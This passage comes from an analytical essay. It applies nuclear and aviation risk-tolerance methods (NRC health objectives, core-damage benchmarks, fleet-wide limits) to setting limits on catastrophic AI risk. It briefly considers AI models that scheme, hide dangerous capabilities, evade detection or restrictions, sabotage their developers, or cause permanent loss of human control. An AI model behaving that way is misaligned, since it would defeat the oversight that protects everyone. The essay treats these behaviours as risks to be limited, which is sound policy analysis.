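Over the same period, an accident with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 has a 7 percent chance of happening, and one with a frequency of 1 in a million has a 0.7 percent chance. This is consistent with General Atomic's view that accidents rarer than 1 in a million were 99 percent certain not to happen. For accidents with frequencies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, the company wanted designers to provide ways to limit the harm.

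The third proposal came from NRC Commissioner Bernthal, who in 1986 wanted the United States to have no more than one severe core damage accident in 100 years. About 100 reactors were operating, so his limit also works out to one accident in 10,000 reactor-years. In *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective*, a memo to the commissioners, NRC executive director Callan (1997) confirms that Bernthal's remarks implied this figure for the plants then operating.

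These arguments are closer than the aviation derivation to what an AI target would need. The British began with accidents per flight hour and did not consider how many hours a fleet would fly. The Forum, General Atomic and Bernthal decided how often the country could tolerate an accident, or how likely one should be, and divided by the expected amount of reactor operation. If the NRC had adopted Bernthal's reasoning, each reactor in a fleet of 200 would have had to meet a limit of 1 in 20,000 a year.

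### The policy of 1986

The NRC published a draft policy in February 1982 with a guideline that plants should normally keep the frequency of a large-scale core melt below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. A revised version in 1983 kept this figure for a two-year trial but ranked it below two limits on the risk of death. The final statement, in August 1986, dropped the core-melt figure, along with a guideline that safety improvements should cost no more than $1,000 for each person-rem of radiation exposure they prevented.

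Two broad goals and two quantitative health objectives remained. The first goal is that nuclear power should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. The second is that its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. To quantify these goals, each health objective limits the added risk of death to 0.1 percent of a risk people already face.

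The policy statement gives only the percentage, but the NRC's 2007 study gives the annual limits in the last column below. Multiplying each limit by 1,000 gives the existing risk it implies.

| Kind of death | People it applies to | Existing annual risk | Limit per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt death from a reactor accident | Average person within 1 mile of the site boundary | 1 in 2,000, from all other accidents | 5 in 10 million |
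| Death from cancer | Average person within 10 miles of the plant | 1 in 500, from all other causes of cancer | 2 in 1 million |

The NRC chose 0.1 percent as a level low enough that people living or working nearby would have no special concern about the plant. It added that a risk above 0.1 percent would not necessarily be significant. The NRC based the percentage on its judgement of what neighbours would accept, not on the accident record or the size of the industry.

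The distances matter because the objectives limit average risk. The 1983 version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles. People far from a plant receive much smaller doses, so including them lowers the average and makes the limit easier to meet. In a 1985 letter, the ACRS supported the change to 10 miles and observed that the cancer limit was really a limit on individual risk, since it did not depend on the number of people affected. The same is true of the final version, even though the NRC wrote the cancer objective to express its goal for society.

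In its 1986 statement, the NRC said it would keep working towards reasonable assurance that no US plant would have a core damage accident, but it did not define that assurance numerically. If 100 reactors operated for 40 years at a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one such accident would be 33 percent, assuming independence. As with aviation's "extremely improbable", the wording suggests a lower risk over the life of a fleet than the numerical target implies.

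### How 1 in 10,000 came back

The health objectives were hard to apply because analysts had to model every step from equipment failures to deaths, including the effects of weather and where people lived. In 1987 the ACRS proposed a hierarchy of simpler measures beneath them. It recommended a core melt frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for all but a few existing plants, and less than a 1 in 10 chance of a large release once a core had melted.

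The NRC accepted the figure of one core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years in June 1990. *Implementation of the Safety Goals* (Chilk, 1990), a memo that conveyed the commissioners' decisions to the staff, calls it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging rules on accident prevention. But the commissioners decided that such figures should not become requirements in themselves, because the results of probabilistic risk assessments were still too uncertain. The figure, which had begun as a goal in 1980 and reappeared as a fleet argument in 1981, became an aid to judging whether plants met the health objectives.

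A benchmark for releases took longer. The 1986 statement had suggested that large releases should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define "large". Staff first tried to define a large release as one that could cause a single early death outside the plant. By 1993 they had concluded that a limit of one in a million would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, however "large" was defined. For example, suppose 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant, and a release kills one of them. At one such release in a million years, the average person's annual risk is 1 in a billion, or 1/500 of the limit for prompt death. In 1993 the NRC stopped trying to define a large release.

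The NRC's staff turned instead to large early releases, meaning those that happen before people nearby have had time to evacuate. In 1997 they proposed a benchmark of one such release in 100,000 reactor-years. Multiplying the two ACRS figures from 1987, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10, gives the same rate.

Whether these benchmarks are strict enough depends on how likely an accident is to kill someone who lives nearby:

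annual risk to an individual = frequency of the accident × chance of death if it happens

Dividing each health objective by its benchmark gives the highest chance of death at which the benchmark still works.

| Benchmark per reactor-year | Health objective it stands in for | Highest chance of death that still meets the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage, 1 in 10,000 | Cancer death, 2 in 1 million | 1 in 50 for the average person within 10 miles |
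| Large early release, 1 in 100,000 | Prompt death, 5 in 10 million | 1 in 20 for the average person within 1 mile |

The NRC considers both benchmarks sufficient for existing light-water reactors. That conclusion depends on how much radioactive material these reactors contain, how quickly it could escape, and how well people nearby could respond. It does not automatically apply to other designs, and for some of them "core damage" may not be a useful category.

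The worked example in the 2007 study shows how widely core damage accidents differ in severity. Its most frequent sequence begins with a loss of cooling water, after which the seals on the reactor's pumps fail. This sequence has an average estimated frequency of about 1 in 40,000 per year and would give someone a mile away a dose of about 0.4 rem in 24 hours. That is four times the annual limit for public exposure from normal operation, but far below a lethal dose. In a much rarer sequence, with a frequency of about 1 in 40 million per year, the plant loses outside power and then its backup supply of water to the steam generators. The dose would then be about 256 rem, and the NRC considers early death quite likely above 300 to 400 rem. Most of the core damage frequency in such a plant therefore comes from accidents that would kill few or no people outside it.

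The core damage benchmark is stricter than the health objectives. Callan told the commissioners in 1997 that some plants met the health objectives but not the benchmark. The ACRS wanted to make the benchmark a fundamental goal. Callan thought the public might understand such a goal more easily than the health objectives, and that it would avoid the highly uncertain calculation of what happens after a core melts. But he feared that adopting it without a matching goal for releases would suggest that containment mattered less, so he recommended waiting. When the staff proposed adding both benchmarks to the policy in 2001, the commissioners refused, and the 1986 statement remains unchanged.

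The benchmarks still affect the NRC's decisions. When the NRC considers requiring improvements at existing reactors, it uses core damage frequency to help decide whether they would increase safety substantially enough to be justified. Under guidelines that its staff drafted in 1997, any change proposed for a plant above either benchmark would have to reduce the relevant frequency or leave it unchanged. But the NRC did not intend its safety goals to determine whether a particular plant should have a licence. It normally treats compliance with its ordinary regulations as the evidence of adequate protection, and uses the goals to help judge whether those regulations are good enough. In 1989 the ACRS had argued that the regulations should be judged by whether the plants licensed under them met the goals as a class.

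The agency compares average estimates with the objectives, so uncertainty is another reason for caution. In the 2007 example, the average estimate for the pump-seal sequence is a quarter of the core damage benchmark, but the 95th-percentile estimate is 1.2 in 10,000, which would put the plant over the benchmark from that sequence alone. Under the policy, the staff were meant to consider such ranges, but Callan acknowledged that in practice they had not attached confidence levels to their comparisons.

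### Why the limit does not tighten as the fleet grows

A person who lives near one reactor is in little more danger if the country builds another hundred reactors far away. Regulators can therefore allow each new plant the same individual risk as the first, and everybody's risk can stay within the objective while the expected number of accidents and deaths rises. Suppose 50,000 people live within 10 miles of each plant, and each plant gives them exactly the permitted cancer risk of 2 in 1 million per year. One plant then causes an expected 0.1 deaths a year, 100 plants cause 10, and 440 plants cause 44, while each person's risk stays at 2 in 1 million.

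The number of people around each plant does not affect the limit either. Bernthal objected in 1986 that a reactor in New York's Central Park could meet the health objectives. If 5 million people lived within 10 miles of it, a reactor at the limit would cause an expected 10 deaths a year, compared with 0.1 for the plant with 50,000 neighbours, and both would comply. He wanted the objective for society to account for population density. In 1997 Callan listed the same problem among the concerns that a revised policy might address. The second goal was about society, but in practice the staff calculated the risk to an individual.

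Other rules partly make up for this. The 1986 statement emphasises siting reactors in less populated areas and requires emergency planning. But the objectives still set no limit on the total. They also don't count land that people have to abandon, so a very expensive accident that kills nobody can have almost no effect on whether the health objectives are met. Callan pointed to Chernobyl as evidence that contaminated land can be a major cost to society. The commissioners considered the question again after the 2011 accident at Fukushima, and in 2013 they decided to improve the guidance on weighing costs and benefits instead of setting a new goal for property damage.

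The core damage benchmark does count such accidents, but it is also the same for every reactor. If every reactor is at the benchmark, the average time between accidents is 10,000 years divided by the number of reactors. The table compares about 100 reactors, roughly the US fleet, with about 440, roughly the number in the world, and with two much larger fleets of small reactors. Replacing 100 reactors of 1,000 megawatts each would take 2,000 reactors of 50 megawatts each.

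| Reactors | Average interval at 1 in 10,000 | Chance of at least one accident in 30 years | Average interval at 1 in 100,000 | Limit that would keep the interval at 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 years | 26% | 1,000 years | 1 in 10,000 |
| 440 | 23 years | 73% | 227 years | 1 in 44,000 |
| 2,000 | 5 years | 99.8% | 50 years | 1 in 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 year | Practically 100% | 10 years | 1 in 1 million |

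The chances in the third column assume a rate of one accident in 10,000 reactor-years and that accidents are independent, which may not be true of reactors on the same site. Actual accident rates may be well below the benchmark, or above it.

Small reactors contain less radioactive material, so an accident in one should do less harm, and a limit based on individual risk allows for this. A 50-megawatt reactor could have core damage accidents more often than a large one and still expose its neighbours to the same annual risk. A country that wants to limit how many accidents happen, as the Forum and Bernthal did, would use the figures in the last column of the table. In the fleet of 2,000, each small reactor would have to be 20 times less likely to suffer core damage than each of the large reactors the fleet replaced, even though the two fleets generated the same electricity.

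The NRC's approach works for individuals because the danger from a reactor is mostly local. A catastrophe caused by a scheming AI model might not be. If a model could harm people anywhere, every training run would add to everyone's risk. If 1,000 runs each raised everyone's existing risk of accidental death by the NRC's permitted 0.1 percent, together they would roughly double that risk. Applying the health objectives to each run separately would therefore fail to protect even individuals. A regulator would have to apply the 0.1 percent limit to all the runs combined and divide it among them.

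### Stricter targets and the rules of 2026

Reactor designers adopted a stricter figure before the regulator did. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body funded by utilities, set a goal of 1 core damage accident in 100,000 reactor-years for future light-water reactors, and General Electric used the same figure for its advanced boiling-water reactor. The institute called this an investment protection goal. It had a separate public safety goal, that any accident expected more often than once in a million years should expose someone half a mile away to less than 25 rem.

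The distinction goes back to an argument that Chauncy Starr of the institute made in 1981. An accident can destroy a plant without harming anyone outside it, so the owner may have a financial reason to want more safety than the public demands. But Starr saw that owners have less reason to pay for features that protect the public rather than the plant, such as containment and remote sites, and that a regulator has to check that companies act in their own long-term interest.

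The NRC welcomed the tenfold improvement but did not require it. According to Chilk's memo, the commissioners expected new designs to be safer than old ones but decided not to turn the industry's objectives into new rules. Later that month they rejected 1 in 100,000 as a core damage limit for advanced designs. Even so, the NRC estimates that core damage is at least ten times less likely in newer designs than in reactors now operating. At 1 in 100,000, a fleet of 1,000 reactors would have an accident about once a century, the same rate as 100 reactors at the older benchmark, so the safety of a growing fleet now depends on designers doing better than the NRC requires.

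For reactors that do not use water as a coolant, the NRC has returned to using the health objectives directly. In 2020 it endorsed an industry method for choosing which accidents a design must withstand. The method adds up the risk from all of these accidents and compares the total with the limits of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in 1 million for cancer. It measures risk per plant-year instead of per reactor-year, so several small reactors in one plant would share one limit, and each reactor's share would shrink as the owner added more. The limit works like a fleet limit for the reactors at a single site.

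In 2019, Congress asked for licensing rules that could cover any reactor technology, and the NRC began writing them as Part 53 of its regulations. According to *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), a paper by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an advocacy group, a central difficulty was deciding how an applicant could show adequate protection without relying on the many detailed requirements that had built up around existing reactors. Overall measures of risk were an obvious candidate, since applicants and the NRC had used them for decades as one factor among several. Without the detailed requirements, they would have to rely on these measures more heavily.

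On 1 July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed much broader changes to its rules, covering almost every stage of a plant's life and including one section of Part 53. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" and speed up the safe deployment of new reactors. The public could comment until 31 August, and the agency planned to publish the final rule in December.

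The proposal would give probabilities a larger role. According to the NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a presentation for a public meeting in August, the agency would group possible accidents by the frequency of the events that start them. Some groups would need the traditional conservative analysis, others a more realistic one, and others no regulatory treatment unless a regulation specifically required it. Plant owners could use PRA results to show that a change to a plant would cause no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident. They could also propose risk-based alternatives to existing acceptance criteria, if these kept the same level of safety.

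Each of these comparisons covers one plant or one kind of event. Neither the announcement nor the presentation includes a limit that would fall as the number of reactors rose. If the new rules succeeded in doubling the US fleet to 200 reactors, and every reactor exactly met the old benchmark, the expected rate of core damage accidents would rise from one every 100 years to one every 50, twice the frequency that Bernthal was prepared to accept.

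## How much risk from a whole fleet counts as tolerable

British regulators had to decide that one accident in 10 million flight hours was tolerable before they could divide that rate among 100 failure conditions. Regulators have made such decisions in several ways, usually by comparing the new risk with one that people already face.

### Four ways to choose a level

The British started from the existing accident record. European transport regulators do much the same under a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains it as a rule that a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. A regulator can apply this to a new train because older trains do the same job and have an accident record. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is an earlier model. AI companies often report "marginal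 risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline, but the baseline may be human performance, the company's previous model or competitors' models. If the baseline moves with each release, increases too small to look alarming individually will compound. Ten successive models that each raised the risk by 10 percent would leave it at 2.6 times its original level.

Regulators can also limit a new risk to a small fraction of existing ones, as the NRC did with its 0.1 percent rule. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes a similar proposal by Chauncey Starr for nuclear power. His upper limit was an annual risk of death of about 1 in 10,000 per person, roughly the risk people routinely accept, and his design target was about a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death unacceptable above 1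 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those figures, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. These limits require statistics only on older dangers, so a regulator could apply them to a technology with no accident record.

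A third approach is to ask that the new technology be no riskier than its competitors. The NRC could compare nuclear power with coal because a kilowatt-hour from one replaces a kilowatt-hour from the other. AI has no such obvious competitor. Human workers are one candidate, but Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a safety standard because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. A rival company's model is another, but that comparison would let a developer justify almost any risk if somebody else was about to build something riskier.

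Finally, a regulator can make the limit fall faster than the number of deaths rises. Koessler and colleagues describe limits that fall with the square of the death toll. Under the Dutch nuclear rule, an accident that kills at least ten people may happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and an accident with *n* times as many deaths must be *n*² times rarer. The table compares this with a limit that falls only in proportion to the number of deaths.

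| Deaths in one accident | Annual limit, falling in proportion | Annual limit, falling with the square |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 80 trillion | 1 in 64 sextillion |

In the middle column, every size of accident contributes the same expected number of deaths, one every 10,000 years. Under the square rule, accidents that kill 1,000 people may contribute only a hundredth as much as those that kill ten, which reflects an aversion to large disasters. The Dutch did not write their rule for accidents as large as the one in the bottom row, where it would allow one every 64 sextillion years. That is almost five trillion times the age of the universe, and no evidence about an AI system could demonstrate a failure rate that low.

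### Risk to one person and risk to everyone

Individual risk is the annual probability that a given person dies, while societal risk concerns the probability that one event kills many people. A plant can meet a limit on one and fail a limit on the other. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in a million chance each year of releasing a gas that kills all 10,000 people in a nearby town. Each resident's risk equals the level that British nuclear regulators consider broadly acceptable. But the Dutch square rule would allow an accident of this size only once in 100 billion years, a limit the plant would exceed by a factor of 100,000.

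Starr thought that democratic governments used a mix of individual and societal values to set limits, while autocracies and military organisations gave too much weight to societal risk because they wanted to protect the regime. Individual and societal risk would conflict less for an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, because each person's risk of dying would equal the probability of the catastrophe. A limit on individual risk would therefore also limit the total. If all AI development together had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing everyone, every person would face a risk that British regulators would not accept for the neighbours of a nuclear plant. At 1 in a million per year, the individual risk would be broadly acceptable, and the chance of extinction over a century would be about 1 in 10,000. British regulators apply their limits to one plant at a time, but an AI limit would have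 to cover all development combined, because everyone would be exposed to the risk from all of it.

A risk below this kind of ceiling may still be intolerable. Someone who accepts a 1 in a million chance of dying in a year may still object to the same chance that everyone dies together, and the Dutch rule gives that objection heavy weight. Counting deaths also misses part of the harm. If people permanently lost control of AI systems but survived, both the individual risk of death and the risk of many people dying together could be close to zero, much as the NRC's health objectives barely account for abandoned land.

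### What the criteria take for granted

All of these methods assume that the worst possible loss is finite. Engineers usually measure a risk by multiplying its probability by its severity, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies traditional safety assurance to AI, observes that existential catastrophe would appear to have infinite severity. Any probability above zero would then produce an infinite risk, so a chance of 1 in 10 would rank no worse than 1 in 10 billion. ALARP also requires a finite loss. If the loss is 8 billion lives, reducing its probability by 1 in a million saves 8,000 expected lives, which a developer can compare with the cost of a precaution. If the loss is infinite, no precaution is too expensive, so the developer may never stop adding them.

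Companies face the opposite problem when they consider only their own losses. One established technique, risk-bearing capacity, is used to estimate how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. Because a company can lose no more than everything it has, an assessment based on its own capacity would treat a disaster that bankrupts it and one that kills millions as about equally serious.

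The methods also depend on people surviving a failure and learning from it. Regulators based the original aviation figure on accidents they could count and investigate, and the NRC defined its safety goals in response to Three Mile Island. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that irreversible or global harm would remove the feedback that let other industries improve gradually. They add that an AI system might hide dangerous capabilities or get around restrictions, so an accident could also come without warning.

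A last assumption is that the people at risk get something in return. Airline passengers choose to fly, and the neighbours of a reactor use electricity even if they never chose the reactor. A worldwide AI failure would also harm people who had never used AI, though they might still benefit from AI through new medicines, for example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company will consider whether benefits to the world justify the risks of its models, but the company would be making that judgement for billions of people who had no say.

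### Ten crashes and one loss of control

Suppose ten airliners crash over 30 years, each killing all 160 people on board, for a total of 1,600 deaths. A 1 in 5 million chance of an AI failure that kills 8 billion people has the same expected number of deaths. Someone who counts only expected deaths would consider the two equally bad.

In practice the crashes would come one at a time, and investigators would have a chance after each one to prevent the next. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after its second crash, but early enough to avoid most of the deaths that the FAA had projected. Nobody could take a fleet of AI systems out of service after a permanent loss of control.

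The expected number of failures also stops being a useful measure if the first failure is final. Over 100 independent training runs, each with a 5 percent chance of failure, the expected number is five, but there could never be a second failure. The relevant measure is the chance of at least one failure, which is 99.4 percent in this example. A regulator would therefore need to limit that chance over the whole period of danger. Limiting the average number of failures per year would not be enough.

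*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) expresses this in "nines of reliability". A system that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time has three nines, and each extra nine divides the chance of failure by ten. If the annual risk stayed constant, an extra nine would also make a civilisation last ten times as long on average:

| Annual chance of catastrophe | Nines | Average time until it happens | Chance within 100 years |
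|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 1,000 years | 9.5% |
| 10 times lower | 4 | 10,000 years | 1% |
| 1,000 times lower | 6 | 1 million years | 0.01% |

The paper acknowledges that the constant rate is a simplification. If the danger is concentrated in a few years while people learn to build advanced AI safely, a higher annual risk for a short time could be better than a lower one that never ends.

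The paper also argues that existential risks "cannot be tolerated even once". Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) follow this reasoning in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* and conclude that the probability of the most severe harms must be zero. They base this on a survey of five industries, all of which combine probabilities with deterministic requirements, which a design must meet however unlikely the danger. For example, an airliner must still be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme certifies submarines on evidence that inspectors can verify, which rules out probabilistic assessments.

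These examples do not quite support a limit of zero. The takeoff rule guarantees that an aircraft can survive one specified failure, but other combinations of failures can still destroy it, so the FAA also needs its one-in-a-billion limit. For AI, Touzet and colleagues concede that developers cannot test directly for loss of control and do not understand their models well enough to list every credible accident in advance. With current methods, a literal limit of zero would amount to a ban on any model that could conceivably cause such a disaster. Some people would welcome that ban, but it would not be a target for building the technology safely.

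A limit above zero raises a problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If a large enough disaster justifies action at any probability, a person could block almost any project by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the possibility of a huge disaster should call for action even when its probability is low. It also argues that Pascal's mugging does not arise for AI at present, because the probabilities people give are very far from tiny.

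### Proposals for AI limits

Koessler and colleagues describe the form a limit could take but give no numbers. A developer might have to show, for example, that its system does not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They prefer risk limits to capability thresholds in principle, because a risk limit refers directly to the harm people want to avoid, but they think capabilities are easier to evaluate reliably. They recommend defining a limit on risk, using it to choose capability thresholds, and basing most decisions on the thresholds. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limit.

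The NRC's core damage benchmark is a similar proxy for the risk of death, but analysts can model how a damaged core leads to deaths. The equivalent models for AI are much less developed. Touzet and colleagues describe one attempt by Murray (2025), who showed cybersecurity experts tasks of increasing difficulty that an AI model could solve. The experts then estimated the probability that attackers using that model would complete one step of a cyberattack. This connects a test score to a probability, but only for one step in one kind of attack, and it relies on the experts' judgement.

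*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2025) recommends setting thresholds with a margin of safety, estimating both the likelihood and the severity of harm, and comparing each model with a suitable base case to see whether it increases risk minimally or substantially. The paper does not give definitive likelihoods, explaining that estimates for rare or new catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. It favors "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. Its definition of intolerable risk covers discrimination and economic loss as well as weapons and loss of human oversight. No single probability could suit all of these, so a regulator who adopted the definition would need something like the FAA's severity classes.

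Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, describe one way to write a limit into law. Developers would estimate the probability of harm and its size, in deaths or economic damage. Before allowing deployment, regulators would compare the result with a tolerance fixed in advance. The proposal leaves the tolerance to policymakers. *Open Problems* also gives no figure, but it lists two unsolved problems that anyone setting one would have to address: how to tie acceptance criteria to actual harms, and how to measure risk so that increases across the whole industry remain visible.

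A regulator would also have to choose which event to limit. One method that Touzet and colleagues review estimates the risk of misuse by multiplying the chances that a model has a capability, that someone then misuses it, and that harm follows. A similar calculation for scheming would start with the chance that a training run produces a schemer. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, and 1 in 10 schemers escaped detection, and 1 in 100 of those caused a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 in a million per run. The run would exceed a limit of 1 in 10,000 on scheming but meet the same limit on catastrophe. The NRC made the same distinction when it set separate benchmarks for core damage and large early releases.

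### What companies and the European Union use now

At the 2024 summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union said they intended to set thresholds for intolerable AI risk, but companies have mostly set their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that risk tolerances for AI are often implicit in company policies and practices, although some regulations define unacceptable risks.

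Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, and none stated a tolerance that combined a level of harm with a probability. Many companies relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The scores reflect what companies had put in writing by late 2025, so a company could have been more careful in practice than its framework suggests.

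Anthropic's policy sets numerical thresholds for some AI capabilities but not for the risk it would tolerate. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, the first version defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would need to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The company committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The version in force since July 2026 includes some precise thresholds. One applies when models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or when AI doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities. For models that could sabotage their developer's work and make a later global catastrophe much more likely, the policy recommends that the developer make "a strong argument" that the models will not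 do this.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped an earlier commitment to reduce its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It argued that the total risk depends on every developer, and that a careful company that paused alone could leave the least careful ones to set the pace. If five developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and one cuts its chance to zero, the fleet's total risk falls only from 4.9 to 3.9 percent. But if every company reasoned this way, none would reduce its own share. Anthropic's preferred solution is for outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers. In the policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) says that its new Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the August report rated undetected severe misalignment only in words, as "very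 unlikely".

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires more explicit commitments. Under its fourth commitment, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies must specify criteria for accepting systemic risk and use them to decide whether to develop or release a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the criteria must include measurable tiers based on model capabilities, and that companies must set the criteria in advance so that they cannot relax them just before a release. But each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. If ten companies each accepted an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year, all ten could meet their own criteria while the combined chance was about 1 percent per year.

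### Who should choose the number, and whether it would mean anything

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over the public's right to decide how much risk is tolerable. They say these groups have used talk of an arms race and "speculative" existential risks to justify weaker safety standards, especially for military AI. They cite Starr's view that in a democracy a technical expert's role ends with measuring the risk, and that elected representatives and regulators should decide how much to accept.

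Most of the proposals agree with Khlaaf and Myers West about who should decide how much risk is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues favour regulators, Touzet and colleagues defer to policymakers, and Raman and colleagues want deliberation among many groups. They disagree about what to do until that decision is made. A company that declines to state a tolerance still has one, because it has to decide which safeguards are good enough. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit figure at least lets outsiders criticise the choice and notice if the company later relaxes it. Khlaaf and Myers West also consider existential risk speculative, so a fleet-level limit on catastrophe would not address their main worry, which is that AI will make deadly mistakes in weapons and infrastructure. AI systems used there would need their own limits, and the existing standards for aircraft and reactors apply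 more directly to them.

Participants in the workshop on thresholds at the AI Action Summit had doubts about the numbers themselves. They warned against the analogy with aviation and nuclear power, and against applying one standard to every kind of AI risk when the evidence is so uneven. Cybercrime, for example, is an established problem, while the danger from autonomous AI is newer. According to the OECD's account, a probability can also hide the value judgements behind it. The NRC's 0.1 percent looks like a measurement but rests on the commissioners' judgement.

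Readers can also misread a precise figure. *Affirmative safety* (2024), which presents nuclear regulation as a model for AI, says in its main text that US plants must keep the risk of fatalities from reactor accidents below 0.1 percent. A footnote explains that this is 0.1 percent of certain other risks. For prompt deaths, the limit is 5 in 10 million per year, which is 2,000 times lower than a reader who missed the footnote might think.

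*Big Bang, Low Bar* answers the complaint about missing data with the example of the space shuttle Challenger. The engineers who warned against the launch in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and risk managers often have to work with imprecise, contested probabilities based on expert judgement. Someone must still decide whether a launch or a training run goes ahead, even if nobody estimates the risk. This is a good reason to make estimates, but it does not make them accurate enough to enforce a limit. A regulator can state a limit exactly without false precision, because a limit is a choice. False precision arises when a developer gives an exact estimate of its own risk to show that it complies.

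### Current estimates beside the limits

People's estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are far above any limit that regulators use for aircraft or reactors. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares a 2023 survey of 1,321 AI researchers with a later survey of the audience at a Harvard University event. The researchers' median estimate of the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5 percent, and their mean was 16.2 percent. The audience answered a similar question before the event began, and their mean was 50.5 percent. The higher figure does not show that opinion in general had shifted, because people who attend an event on existential risk are likely to be more worried than most, and the organisers had added wording about AI development being "unimpeded".

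The 2023 question set no time limit, so the table spreads each estimate evenly over a century. It then compares the resulting annual risk with a total of 1 in a million per year, the risk to an individual that British nuclear regulators consider broadly acceptable.

| Estimate | Overall chance | Chance per year over a century | Multiple of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, median | 5% | 1 in 2,000 | About 500 |
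| AI researchers, mean | 16.2% | 1 in 570 | About 1,800 |
| Harvard audience, mean | 50.5% | 1 in 140 | About 7,000 |

The comparison is rough because the survey question covered disempowerment as well as death, and all causes of an AI catastrophe, not only scheming. Opinions also vary widely, and a mean three times the median suggests that some researchers gave very high answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be because learning about safety makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to learn about it.

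The conclusion does not depend on settling these disagreements. The risk would be as low as 1 in a million per year only if the researchers' median estimate were about 500 times too high, and as low as the level British regulators call unacceptable only if it were about five times too high. The gap is larger if the danger is concentrated in the next ten years, since 5 percent over ten years is about 1 in 200 per year. A regulator could therefore use 1 in a million per year as a ceiling for all AI development without claiming that a lower risk would be acceptable, even if it knew the true risk only to within a factor of 100.

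## What would take the place of the flight hour or reactor-year

After a regulator sets a ceiling for all AI development, it has to divide that ceiling among the things developers do. AI has no established equivalent of the flight hour or the reactor-year.

### What a unit has to do

A unit of exposure is useful if people can count it, one unit is much like another, risk grows in proportion to the number of units, and somebody is responsible for each one. The flight hour does well on all four, partly because engineers have adapted how they use it. Airlines log their hours, and the manufacturer is responsible for the design and the airline for the operation. But an hour that includes a landing is more dangerous than an hour of cruising, so the FAA averages over typical flights. That average would be misleading for aircraft that fly long routes far from any airport, so for those engineers have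 to consider the longest flight and the longest diversion instead.

Proportionality also depends on maintenance. New parts fail more often because of manufacturing defects, and old parts because of wear. The FAA tells engineers to use the steady failure rate between those two periods. If a part would wear out during the aircraft's life, engineers can work out when mechanics should replace it. Without those replacements, the second 10,000 hours would be more dangerous than the first.

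Engineers can convert a failure limit from one unit to another if they know how the units are related. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses the example of a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The limit for losing the warning is 1 in 1,000 per flight hour, and an average flight lasts four hours. The safety analysis allots 4 in 10,000 per flight to signs that the image-recognition model misses. An average flight passes two such signs, so the allotment becomes 2 in 10,000 per sign. A similar conversion for AI would require knowing, for example, how often an hour of ordinary use gives a model a chance to do serious harm, and nobody has published that figure.

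The table compares five candidates for AI.

| Unit | Can people count it? | Are units alike? | Does risk grow in proportion? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Yes, for large published models | No, runs differ in size and method | Roughly, for goals acquired in training | The developer |
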